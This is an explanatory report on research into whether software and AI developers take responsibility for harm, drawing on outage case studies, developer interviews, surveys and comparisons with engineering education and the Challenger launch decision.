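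Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included many at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California San Diego detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could monitor, or about a third. The failed services included some that staff use to care for patients, such as health records and scans, though the researchers could not tell whether anybody was harmed.

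CrowdStrike stated in its standard terms that its products were not fault-tolerant and not meant for life-support systems, air traffic control or other uses where failure could kill. It still sold to hospitals and emergency services. Each side could say the other was responsible for the danger, the hospitals because they had bought the product from a specialist, and CrowdStrike because it had warned them in writing not to depend on it.

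Defenders of software can point out that no aircraft crashed because of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Flight controls do not run on ordinary Windows computers, because aviation standards kept general-purpose code out of the systems where it would have been most dangerous. Delta's trouble was mostly with the systems that matched crews to flights.

CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage without aviation's methods. Its own review found that its tests accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so they never exposed the mismatch. The company also sent the file to everyone at once. Web companies routinely try a change on a small share of machines first, and CrowdStrike did this with new versions of its program but not with files of rules. It has since begun to release the rules in stages too.

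A very similar failure occurred 16 months later at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to recognise automated visitors. The file then listed more items than the program that read it could accept, and the program crashed across the company's network. Many large websites were unavailable for about three hours. Cloudflare published a frank explanation the same day. A blameless review only helps other companies if they check their own systems for the same weakness, and Cloudflare's engineers had had more than a year to read about the weakness at CrowdStrike.

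A routine update can also lead to deaths. On 18 September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall, and for about 13 hours hundreds of emergency calls failed to get through. The authorities linked at least two deaths to the failure. Wayne mentions that years earlier, in the United States, a counter in call-routing software reached its limit and cut off emergency calls for millions of people.

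Some standards do deal with borrowed code. Under IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, a company that builds a general-purpose component into a critical device must state what the device needs from it and check its published faults. But the standard covers only the device, not the hospital around it. The computers that hold the drug charts may be ordinary office machines, and a nurse who cannot open a chart may give the wrong dose. To find that hazard, someone at the hospital has to go through the hospital's work as ICI's engineers went through their pipes, and ask what happens on each ward if the computers stop working.

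## Do software developers see harm as outside their job?

The people who write a hospital's software could also ask what happens on the wards when it stops working. Critics say that programmers rarely ask such questions because they think harm is somebody else's concern. But a developer who does nothing about a possible harm could be in any of four positions, each with a different remedy:

- The developer has not noticed the harm. Better training might help.
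- The developer has noticed it but thinks that somebody else should deal with it, such as the customer. The remedy is to settle who is responsible.
- The developer accepts a duty to prevent it but lacks the time, money or authority. Ethics lessons would mostly make this person unhappier.
- The developer has correctly judged that the risk is small. Nothing needs fixing.

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have asked programmers about this in interviews and surveys. Their results fit the usual complaint only in part.

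### People who have done both jobs

Hillel Wayne's interviews with 17 engineers who became software developers come closest to a direct comparison between fields. Wayne accepted only people who had worked professionally in both fields for at least a year each. They had spent between 18 months and more than 15 years in traditional engineering, working on things like mines, oil rigs and computer chips.

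Fifteen of the 17 thought software engineering was real engineering, but many of them felt less responsible for their software than for the physical things they had built. Wayne writes in *What engineering can teach (and learn from) us* that they "cared less" about the software however hard they tried, but does not say how many felt this way. One man who used to make sensors had handled them every day, seen them installed and shaken hands with the customers, and he thought this had made his team more careful about what it promised. Another said mistakes in the healthcare software he now writes can kill people, but he cannot walk around the neighbourhood and see it working. A former civil engineer said that typical software engineers spend less time asking where a thing will fail than he used to.

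If a survey found engineers more conscientious than programmers, the reason might be that conscientious people choose engineering. Interviewing people who have done both jobs avoids this problem. Wayne's interviewees took the same conscience and training from one job to the other, so if they cared less afterwards, the new work or colleagues had probably changed them. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues had a similar experience in drug discovery, where years of work on poisonous substances did not make them think about misuse when they were working at a computer.

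Self-selection weakens the comparison. Everyone Wayne interviewed had chosen to leave traditional engineering, and those who stayed may have had a stronger sense of responsibility that they would have kept after moving to software. The interviewees had also agreed to talk to someone writing about whether software is engineering, so they probably had opinions on it. People usually like to justify a change of career, which makes their criticism of software more believable, but they may also remember their old job too fondly.

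All of Wayne's interviewees had moved from traditional engineering to software, so he could not separate the effect of software work from that of getting older or more cynical. He looked for people who had moved the other way and found none. A programmer who began to worry more about harm after moving to bridge engineering would be good evidence that the work itself matters.

Wayne suggests that because software is intangible, it is easier to blame a fault on computers in general than on one's own team. This may be right, but his interviewees also got new managers and new deadlines, and he did not try to separate these influences. Poor record-keeping is an unlikely cause, because almost all of them praised version control, the software that programmers use to record each change to their code and who made it. A chemical engineer recalled that at his old job he needed physical signatures from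 everybody before a project could go ahead, so one person working from home could delay it by a day.

The man in healthcare software knew that his mistakes could kill people. His case suggests that people can know about a danger without feeling it strongly, and it does not fit the idea that developers fail to notice harm.

### What counts as harm?

Two small Finnish studies looked at what AI developers regard as harm. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, interviewed eight people working on three healthcare prototypes. One was meant to detect social marginalisation, another to help diagnose memory illnesses from speech, and the third to help people navigate indoors.

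The developers considered only physical harm relevant, and thought their systems could not cause any. A data analyst on the marginalisation project admitted the tool might affect how a region distributed its money or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". People might take the memory test without supervision, and a wrong result could frighten a healthy person or falsely reassure a sick one. The team thought it was enough to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis.

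These developers felt responsible for writing code without errors and keeping personal data secure, and they had established ways of doing both. Only the marginalisation team made sure it understood its algorithms in depth, and it was also the only team formally required to. The other two teams used components from outside suppliers without knowing much about how those components worked. Developers who thoroughly meet the specification but do little else will miss any danger it omits. Nancy Leveson blames such omissions for nearly all accidents involving software.

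The other study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), covered five companies, including a vehicle maker, a consulting firm and a small healthcare business. The researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics", which people understand in different ways, and asked practical questions about things like documentation and unexpected results. When they did ask about ethics directly, all six interviewees said it was useful to their organisation but that their development practices took no account of it.

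Most of the six developers could name something their company did to prevent or limit harm, such as testing a product on a small scale first or providing a backup system. But they left the main responsibility with the user. Doctors, for example, were supposed to judge the system's advice for themselves. The developers also thought users had little need to know how the systems worked. One, whose software gave suggestions to paper mill workers, said the workers did not really know what happened inside it and did not need to. Without that knowledge, the workers would probably struggle to tell a bad suggestion from a good one.

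The healthcare developer felt more personally responsible than the others, apparently because some users' well-being depended directly on the product. But this developer also said the company thought less about ethics because strict regulations had already settled so much. British opponents of boiler inspection predicted this effect of regulation in the 1870s, though one developer's remark is weak evidence that they were right.

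Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers lack the skills to assess harm fully and need better tools and methods. This conclusion only partly fits the idea that developers do not notice harm. The healthcare teams could think of social effects when interviewers asked, so it was more that they did not count these effects as harm than that they overlooked them. The two studies are better evidence that developers pass responsibility to users, but they cover only 14 people, and the healthcare projects were still prototypes.

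People in other fields also define harm narrowly. BP's managers at Texas City tracked the rate of falls and cuts while the danger of an explosion grew, and most chemists' codes of conduct did not cover weapons. If Finnish researchers had interviewed 14 industrial chemists, they might have heard a lot about burns and fumes and very little about what customers did with the product.

### One module at a time

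Programmers divide a large system into modules, each with a limited job, so that people can use or repair one without understanding the rest. David Parnas set out this principle in 1972 and called it "information hiding". It helps safety, because a fault is easier to find and correct in a small, separate piece of code. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that dividing work this way also teaches developers that whatever happens outside their own module is not their responsibility.

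Researchers interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. To show how many groups can work on one system, they describe software that detects intruders at the perimeter of a power plant. University researchers publish a method, volunteers turn it into a free tool, a contractor trains the tool on the plant's own cameras, and the plant's staff may adapt it again. If the software then mistakes an employee for an intruder, each group can say another was responsible.

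Three of the interviewees worked at different distances from the final user:

| Distance from the user | What he worked on | How he saw possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Far | A general way to make machine-learning models more accurate | Anybody can abuse machine learning, and his method added nothing to the danger |
| Middle | A free demonstration of machine translation, made from existing parts | The next engineer would know about bias, and the client who put the system into service had final responsibility |
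| Near | Virtual-reality software for defence customers | His company vetted its customers, and programme managers dealt with them so that engineers did not have to |

Another engineer who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making machines. He did not see how he could have stopped a customer from using the pipe for gun barrels.

Widder and Nafus found that the developers they studied consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their own team. This is the clearest evidence that developers see harm but leave preventing it to others. Those in the study often had practical reasons. One said that nobody had given him any time in his working week to think about responsible AI. Another knew all his current clients but did not expect to keep track of them once there were 10,000.

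Some of the engineers took a different view when they saw the people affected or had to explain themselves outside work. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether AI was helping drones to kill people, because he knew that it was. Another watched videos from a client of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client wanted software to track their movements, and she realised it would report them for taking a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only one who watched the footage, which would have made the harm more vivid to her than to her colleagues.

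Modules cannot be the whole explanation. An airliner also has parts from many suppliers, but its manufacturer must satisfy regulators that the complete aircraft is safe, so someone has to consider how the parts behave together. Many AI products have no equivalent of that manufacturer. Law can also change what developers think about. Nearly half of the 27 developers mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, and Widder and Nafus observe that privacy and bias had become normal topics at work after new regulation and well-known scandals, while other harms had not.

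Most developers probably also understand the system around their own code. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work in software. About three-quarters of those who answered the question said that they knew, always or most of the time, how their code would fit into the product. Only a third said that it was always clear how their code would affect users. A developer may therefore know where a piece of code fits in the product but have little idea of how it affects people.

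Other writers have taken up the argument about modularity. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists shared roles and long supply chains among the conditions under which nobody can be held to account, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) makes a similar point. Both cite Widder and Nafus, so they should not count as independent confirmation of the interviews. Aspen Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues say in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. If so, developers who treat an AI model as a self-contained part are mistaken about the technology as well as their duties, because a fault in the model may be impossible to isolate from the product around it.

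### Concerned but overruled

Some developers want to prevent harm but cannot. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system somebody wanted them to work on. They received 115 replies and interviewed 21 of the respondents, who described what they had done about their concerns. The respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, so most were not beginners with no influence. Their most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

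One engineer's experiences show how much the outcome of raising a concern could depend on what it would cost the business. He reported a problem with software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several well-publicised crane accidents, and his colleagues investigated at once and found that somebody had entered the wrong data. On another project, a client wanted software that would round off the GPS coordinates of houses before deciding whether they qualified for insurance. The engineer, who had lost belongings in a flood, warned that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover. He suggested simply adding a third answer, "check further", for houses close to a boundary. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

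The crane problem involved physical danger, a recent series of accidents and a mistake nobody wanted to defend. The insurance problem involved money, and the rounding was deliberate. Widder and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Engineers could often get a bug fixed, had more trouble changing a feature a manager wanted, and had almost no chance when they objected to the whole business. A man who worked for a payday lender said he might as well have asked the founders to close the company.

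Refusing to do the work sometimes succeeded. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and the company reconsidered. Others deliberately did the work badly or moved to another project. One turned down a contract and later regretted it. The company hired someone else, and he thought he could have done more good by taking the job and doing it poorly. Yonatan Zunger proposed codes of ethics with real penalties to address this situation.

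Money and immigration status limited what people could do. Engineers with savings or no children found it easier to resign, and those on American work visas might have to leave the country if they did not quickly find another job. One interviewee argued that programmers had a special duty to be "sticks in the mud" about ethics because they could always find work, even after the financial crash of 2008. That argument depends on the job market, and Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew (*What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*, 2026) that developers had become more afraid of losing a job and not finding another. He also thought many would ignore a great deal for a very high salary.

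Widder and colleagues wanted to hear from people with concerns and recruited partly through discussion channels about software ethics. They warn that their results therefore cannot show how common any concern is. Engineers who had never worried about their work had little reason to reply.

Olson and colleagues surveyed 217 paid volunteers recruited for their software experience, and 57% said their employer's software raised ethical issues. Among those who answered a further question, 38% said their employer had asked them to work on software they considered unethical. About 61% of the people who reported ethical issues felt their employer valued their opinions on those issues, and a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. If these figures are roughly right, most developers have some influence over ethical issues at work, though many have little.

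Women were more likely than men to say that they raised ethical issues with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that doing so changed the product. The reason is unclear because the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so Olson and colleagues could not properly separate the effects of sex and race from those of the country where people worked. About a third of the respondents lived in Africa, where workplaces may have treated ethical issues differently.

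Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 developers. According to IT Brew, more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Those who felt regret could recognise harm, at least afterwards. The 74% is harder to interpret, because some respondents may have thought such a tool was justified, while others may have disliked it but feared for their jobs. The researchers found that refusing this kind of work could damage a career.

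### Do developers judge the risk correctly?

To test whether developers have a sound idea of the risks, researchers need to compare what developers worry about with what goes wrong.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, attempted this for people who build products on pre-trained models, which are AI models already trained by another organisation. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 more, then sorted 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents under the same headings. The table shows how the surveyed developers rated the importance of four of the concerns, from 1 to 5, and how often each appeared in the reports. One incident could come under several headings.

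| Concern | Average importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable results | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |

Developers scored unintended use lowest of the survey's eight concerns, although it was involved in nearly a third of the incidents. In a typical case, a company let software choose which employees to dismiss without anyone checking the decision. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to how people will use their products.

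However, the scores are too close together to support much of a ranking. Even for unintended use, 81% of the developers called the concern very or extremely important, and the highest score for any concern was only 4.56. The incident database is also limited, because it depends on what the public notices and reports. It therefore contains few problems with training data, which users rarely see. It also leaves out products that caused no trouble, so a developer cannot use 270 reports of unintended use to work out how likely a particular product is to cause such an incident.

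The developers' actions on these concerns are more informative. Only three of the 18 interviewees described finding out at the start who would use the software and what might be sensitive for them. Eight relied on the companies that supplied their models to handle safety, and one mentioned using disclaimers to avoid responsibility if something went wrong. In the survey, 83% said that a shortage of people made safety work harder. This is evidence that the same developers both passed safety work to others and lacked the means to do it themselves. A single questionnaire about whether they "care" would not have shown the difference.

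AI researchers seem well aware that their field can do harm. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The British public was less optimistic, with 28% seeing more risks. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) shows that both groups chose the same three main harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The paper also cites an earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

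The team also asked researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI. Nearly a quarter of the 3,718 answers mentioned people using it maliciously, wrongly, too much or without thinking. Only 3% were about people failing to take responsibility, and 1.4% of respondents said nothing worried them. Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand and found, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that few respondents described any particular misuse or said who would be responsible for it.

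The question was about the researchers' worries, not their duties, so their answers don't show that they share the pipe-maker's view that harm always starts after the product has left the building. A researcher who fears misuse might also work hard to prevent it. The British life scientists who attended Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando's seminars said more directly that misuse was a matter for governments.

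Karanam and O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% of the researchers were most worried about AI threatening human existence. Another 4%, counted separately, wrote about keeping AI under control or in line with human values. The 3% does not measure how many take the threat of extinction seriously, because someone who does may still name misinformation as the greater worry. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited sent a complete reply, and 77% of those who took part worked in universities or research organisations. The results are therefore weak evidence about staff at the big AI companies. They may also be out of date, because AI has become far more capable since 2024.

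Concern about safety was common among AI researchers even before chatbots became popular. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 68% thought the field should give safety research a higher priority, though some may have expected other people to do it.

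### The same questions for chemists and programmers

None of these researchers questioned chemists, biologists or working engineers in other fields, so their results cannot show that programmers are more inclined than chemists to treat harm as somebody else's job. Wayne's interviewees could compare two fields from experience, but there were only 17 of them, and all had moved between the fields in the same direction.

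A better study could start inside companies that employ several professions on one product. The maker of an insulin pump, for example, needs software developers, mechanical engineers and chemists. They have the same patients, managers and regulators, so any difference between their answers is more likely to come from their professions. Researchers could ask each of them, in this order:

1. What could go wrong with the pump, and who would get hurt? The interviewer should not suggest any answers.
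2. Who ought to prevent each of these harms?
3. When did you last raise a concern of this kind, and what happened?
4. How likely is each harm? Independent specialists could then check the estimates against records of past faults.

The order matters because a question about who should prevent an overdose would remind everybody that overdoses can happen. For the questions about influence, researchers could adapt the questionnaire in *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), which includes statements on whether people can voice their views on ethics effectively and whether institutions would deal properly with reports of ethical problems. Most of these statements would still make sense if another profession were named instead of computing.

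The study would have to be much larger than the interview studies. Suppose that 60% of mechanical engineers and 50% of developers say that preventing a certain harm is part of their job. With the usual statistical standards, which accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed from each profession is about:

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

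No single pump maker is likely to employ that many people from each profession, so researchers would need to recruit from many companies. They would also need a somewhat larger sample, because colleagues tend to think alike. They should choose names at random from staff lists instead of advertising for volunteers. If only 7.6% replied, as in the University College London survey, they would have to invite about 5,000 people from each profession, and those who cared most about the subject would probably be the most likely to reply. Employers could raise the response rate by giving staff time to take part during working hours.

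People may also exaggerate their sense of duty to an interviewer. Researchers could check by asking participants to review design documents with a hazard planted in another team's part, and counting how many report it. They could repeat the test at companies that make fitness trackers or kitchen gadgets, where regulators demand much less. If developers at the pump makers reported the hazard as often as the mechanical engineers did, and both professions reported it less often at the gadget makers, the employer and its regulators would matter more than the profession. If developers reported it less often than the engineers at both kinds of company, critics of computing would have much better evidence than they have now.

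## Does professional culture change how people handle danger?

Even if a large survey found that software developers worried less about harm than mechanical engineers did, critics of computing would still have to show that the profession caused this difference and that the developers' attitudes led to more harm.

Much of the research on whether a profession changes its members' attitudes concerns engineering students. The best-known study found that students cared less about the public near the end of their training than at the start, which weakens the case for treating engineering as a model for computing.

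### Four years of engineering school

Erin Cech, a sociologist with a degree in electrical engineering, followed 326 students who began engineering in 2003 at four colleges in Massachusetts: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Olin College and Smith College. She surveyed them every spring and again 18 months after graduation, according to the Rice University press release *Engineering education may diminish concern for public welfare issues* (2013).

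Cech used four measures in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* For the first three, students rated how much each of these mattered to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, "social consciousness", averaged students' ratings of how important it was to them personally to improve society, be active in their community, promote racial understanding and help others in need.

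All four measures fell. The average social consciousness score went from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 near graduation, a drop of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. The average student near graduation was about as concerned as a first-year student at the 40th percentile. Among those who took engineering jobs, concern had not recovered 18 months later.

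In the NSPE interview *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), Cech blamed students' declining concern for the public on three beliefs they absorb, rather than on engineering attracting cold-hearted people. The beliefs are that engineers should keep politics out of technical work, that technical skills are separate from social skills and worth more, and that people succeed or fail on their own merits. A student who believes all this may see the question of who a design could harm as a distraction from real engineering.

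She also asked students how much their programmes emphasised various subjects. Those who reported more emphasis on ethical and social issues later showed more concern. Each extra point of emphasis was associated with a rating 0.35 points higher for understanding the consequences of technology and 0.26 points higher for social consciousness. This fits the idea that teaching shapes attitudes, but students who already cared about ethics may have noticed it more in class. One reason to suspect this is that, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the study, the four colleges differed in how strongly they emphasised such subjects, but their students' beliefs hardly differed.

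Cech did not compare engineering students with students in other fields, so her study also cannot show how much of the decline was due to engineering. Students of history or accountancy may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. She told NSPE that a sample of this size could not be the final word.

### A repeat that found no decline

*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to replicate part of Cech's study between 2015 and 2019 at Arizona State, Brigham Young and Purdue universities and the Colorado School of Mines. It measured social consciousness with four questions nearly identical to Cech's. The 278 students scored an average of 2.97 in their first year and 2.95 in their last, a difference that chance could easily explain.

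Other answers were more encouraging. When students rated seven considerations in engineering work, health and safety came first and social considerations last in every survey. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. More also disagreed that users are completely responsible for risky uses of a new technology. The AI engineer who compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines held a similar view of users' responsibility. But students also became somewhat more willing to excuse bad conduct by pointing to whoever was in charge.

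The two studies may have produced different results because the later students were at university during the 2016 presidential election and a national argument about race. Promoting racial understanding became more important to them, and since that was one of the four questions, the increase could have hidden a decline in the other three. Howland and colleagues also relied on volunteers, and most of the 757 students who answered the first survey had dropped out of the study by the end. Those who stayed had initially given similar answers to those who left, but the two groups may have developed differently afterwards.

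So we cannot safely conclude that engineering schools generally make students care less. But neither study found the broad rise in concern that one would expect if these schools made students more protective of the public. The clearest gain was in knowledge. Howland and colleagues gave students eight questions about ethics and professional judgement, and the average number of correct answers rose from 5.6 to 5.9.

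*Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan for a further test at five campuses of California State University, which has far fewer white and wealthy students than Cech's colleges. Students would answer Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. Those who started then would normally graduate in 2029, so the study cannot yet show whether the decline occurs there.

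All this research also measures something rather different from concern about danger. An engineer can lose interest in community work and still check every weld. Students in the survey by Howland and colleagues rated health and safety highest and social considerations lowest, so a fall in Cech's social consciousness score doesn't necessarily mean that bridges or boilers are getting more dangerous.

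### Students who leave and engineers who remember

A profession's attitudes can also change without anybody changing their mind, if the people who care most leave. *Disengaging or Disappearing?* followed 122 students who entered engineering at one university in 2011. Of those who scored in roughly the top quarter for social responsibility, 45% left engineering, compared with 28% of the others. The top quarter contained only about 30 people, so the difference would have disappeared if five more of them had stayed. In a smaller group that entered in 2012, the figures were 44% and 34%.

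Departures like these cannot explain why an individual student becomes less concerned, but they could make a graduating class less concerned than the class that started. They may also need a different remedy, since ethics lessons would do little for students who have already switched to another subject because they found engineering too narrow.

Cech and Cynthia Finelli analysed a representative survey of practising American engineers in *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024). The survey covered over 500 engineers, according to The Conversation's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* Engineers whose degree had included training in their responsibilities to the public were 30% more likely than untrained engineers to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52% more likely to have done something about one.

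People who care about ethics may choose classes that cover it, remember them better and notice more problems later, which would produce the same pattern even if the classes had no effect. But Cech and Finelli found that training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference. If training only reflected existing concern, engineers who sought it from a professional society should also have noticed more problems. This makes it more likely that the classes did some good, though only an experiment could settle it.

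According to Cech in the University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), only about a third of working engineers received this kind of training in their degrees. When Finelli taught a circuits class about conflict minerals, which supply metal for some electronic components, several students objected that they should be learning only technical material. In separate research cited by The Conversation, more than a quarter of the engineering professors interviewed thought that ethics and effects on society lay outside "real" engineering.

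The same survey is evidence that the engineering profession has not settled these questions for its members. Cech said that 17% had met an ethical problem at work serious enough to make them think about leaving. Software engineers who objected to their employers' projects have faced a similar predicament. The finding suggests that a code which puts the public first does not stop employers from asking engineers to ignore it.

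### An experiment with a code of ethics

Computing has its own code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) updated in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code changed what people said they would do in 11 short scenarios. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some reviewed the code first, with instructions to consider it in their decisions, and the others did not.

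The two groups gave similar answers. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was still admirable for the ACM to have an up-to-date code of ethics, but that his team had not found that it affected developers' decisions.

An experiment of this kind can test a cause directly, which Cech's surveys could not. If chance decides who reads the code, a difference in the answers must come from the code or from luck. But the size of the experiment limits what it could detect. If the 168 participants were split evenly, each group had 84 people. With the same statistical standards as in the study of pump makers proposed earlier, and answers divided about equally between yes and no, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect in a single scenario would be:

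√(7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 84) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

Combining 11 scenarios makes the test more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest effect. Some participants may also have known the right answer without help, in which case the code could do little to improve their choices.

The experiment also tested the effect of reading a code for a few minutes, not of working for years in a culture where colleagues ask what could go wrong and managers reward people for finding out. Nobody in the experiment faced a deadline or risked losing a job, whereas Yonatan Zunger proposed codes with real penalties. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the result in arguing that software developers need tighter regulation. They may be right, but the experiment compared a code with no code and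 did not test regulation.

There is also limited evidence that people learn from disasters. Never Work in Theory (2022) notes that participants who knew of a news story about a particular unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more scrupulous to begin with. Researchers could easily test this properly by having a randomly chosen half of the participants read about the Therac-25 before they answer.

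### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers can compare safety climate questionnaires with accident records more easily in factories, construction and other physical work than in software. Three meta-analyses, by Sharon Clarke (2006), Michael Christian and colleagues (2009), and Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010), pool the results of many such comparisons. The table gives some of their correlations, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no link, and −1 would mean that injuries always fell at a constant rate as safety climate improved.

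| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and following safety rules | 0.43 |
| Clarke | Climate and voluntary safety activities | 0.50 |
| Clarke | Climate and accidents | −0.22 |
| Christian and colleagues | One worker's view of the climate and accidents | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | A work group's shared view and accidents | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | An organisation's climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
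| Beus and colleagues | Injuries and the organisation's later climate | −0.29 |

These links are real but modest. With a correlation of −0.24, about 58% of workplaces in the worse half for safety climate would also be in the half with more injuries, compared with 42% of those in the better half. An insurer with thousands of customers could use that difference, but it would be a poor way to judge a single factory.

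Safety climate is more closely related to how workers behave than to whether they get hurt. This makes sense, because injuries also depend on luck. But surveys may exaggerate the link with behaviour, because the same worker often rates both the employer and their own behaviour, and a cheerful person may rate both generously.

The larger problem is that injuries change what people say about safety. After a colleague loses a finger, workers may decide their managers never cared much about it, even if they would have rated those managers highly a month earlier. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted future injuries. A study that compares this year's survey answers with last year's accidents may therefore mistake an effect of the accidents for their cause.

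It is better to survey workers about safety climate before measuring accidents. In Clarke's analysis, the link between climate and accidents held up consistently only in studies that did this, which is some evidence that climate matters. But roofers face more danger than filing clerks whatever their employers are like. If roofers also tend to rate their employers lower, climate will appear to predict injuries that are due to working at height. Poor record-keeping can have the opposite effect and make the link look weaker than it is. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues found that American construction companies with worse climates left more injuries out of their official records, so they may have been less safe than they looked.

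An experiment reported by the psychologist Dov Zohar in 2002 avoids most of these difficulties. Workers at a maintenance centre for heavy equipment told interviewers how often their supervisors talked to them about safety. Some supervisors received the results every week, and their managers also saw the results. These supervisors began discussing safety more, and their workers had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more often and rated the safety climate more highly. The groups whose supervisors received no feedback showed no similar changes.

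Zohar's result is good evidence that an employer can change attitudes and reduce injuries. It is less clear that the change in attitudes reduced the injuries, because supervisors were also watching more closely in response to monitoring by their own managers.

These studies provide little evidence about disasters because they mostly counted everyday injuries, and at American chemical plants a low injury rate did not make a major accident less likely. For rare disasters, researchers have to rely on detailed histories of individual cases.

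### How careful engineers came to launch Challenger

The most influential of these histories is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which took her about a decade. She had expected to confirm the official inquiry's account of managers breaking rules, but she found engineers who followed demanding rules and documented nearly everything.

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two booster rockets in sections. Two rubber rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between sections against hot gas. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers examined a used booster and found that gas had eroded the first ring in one joint. The design was supposed to prevent any such damage.

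The engineers tested the damaged ring and calculated that it could lose considerably more material and still seal. They also noted that the second ring provided a backup, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the damage appeared again on later flights, it was within the range they had already analysed, which seemed to confirm that they understood the problem. Each time the damage got worse, they analysed it again and widened the range. By 1985 they expected some damage, and flights continued while Thiokol worked on a better joint.

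This was the normalisation of deviance. The engineers saw the damage a little at a time, and the crew came home after every flight, so no single decision looked reckless to the people who made it. Somebody who had seen all the damage at once in 1981 might have stopped the flights.

On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. That flight had shown the worst leakage past the first rings in these joints. NASA's managers asked for numbers, but the engineers could not say at what temperature the seals would fail, and they admitted that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat". The managers then overruled their engineers and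 recommended the launch.

Better evidence was available that night. The engineers had left flights without damage out of their charts, but the official inquiry later compared all the earlier flights. The seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was less than 1 in 200.

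In Vaughan's account, NASA rejected the warning from Thiokol's engineers partly because of its own rigour. The agency expected engineers to support every recommendation with measurements, which usually protected against guesswork. Thiokol's engineers had a worrying pattern and a physical explanation but no precise number, so their argument was weak by the usual standards.

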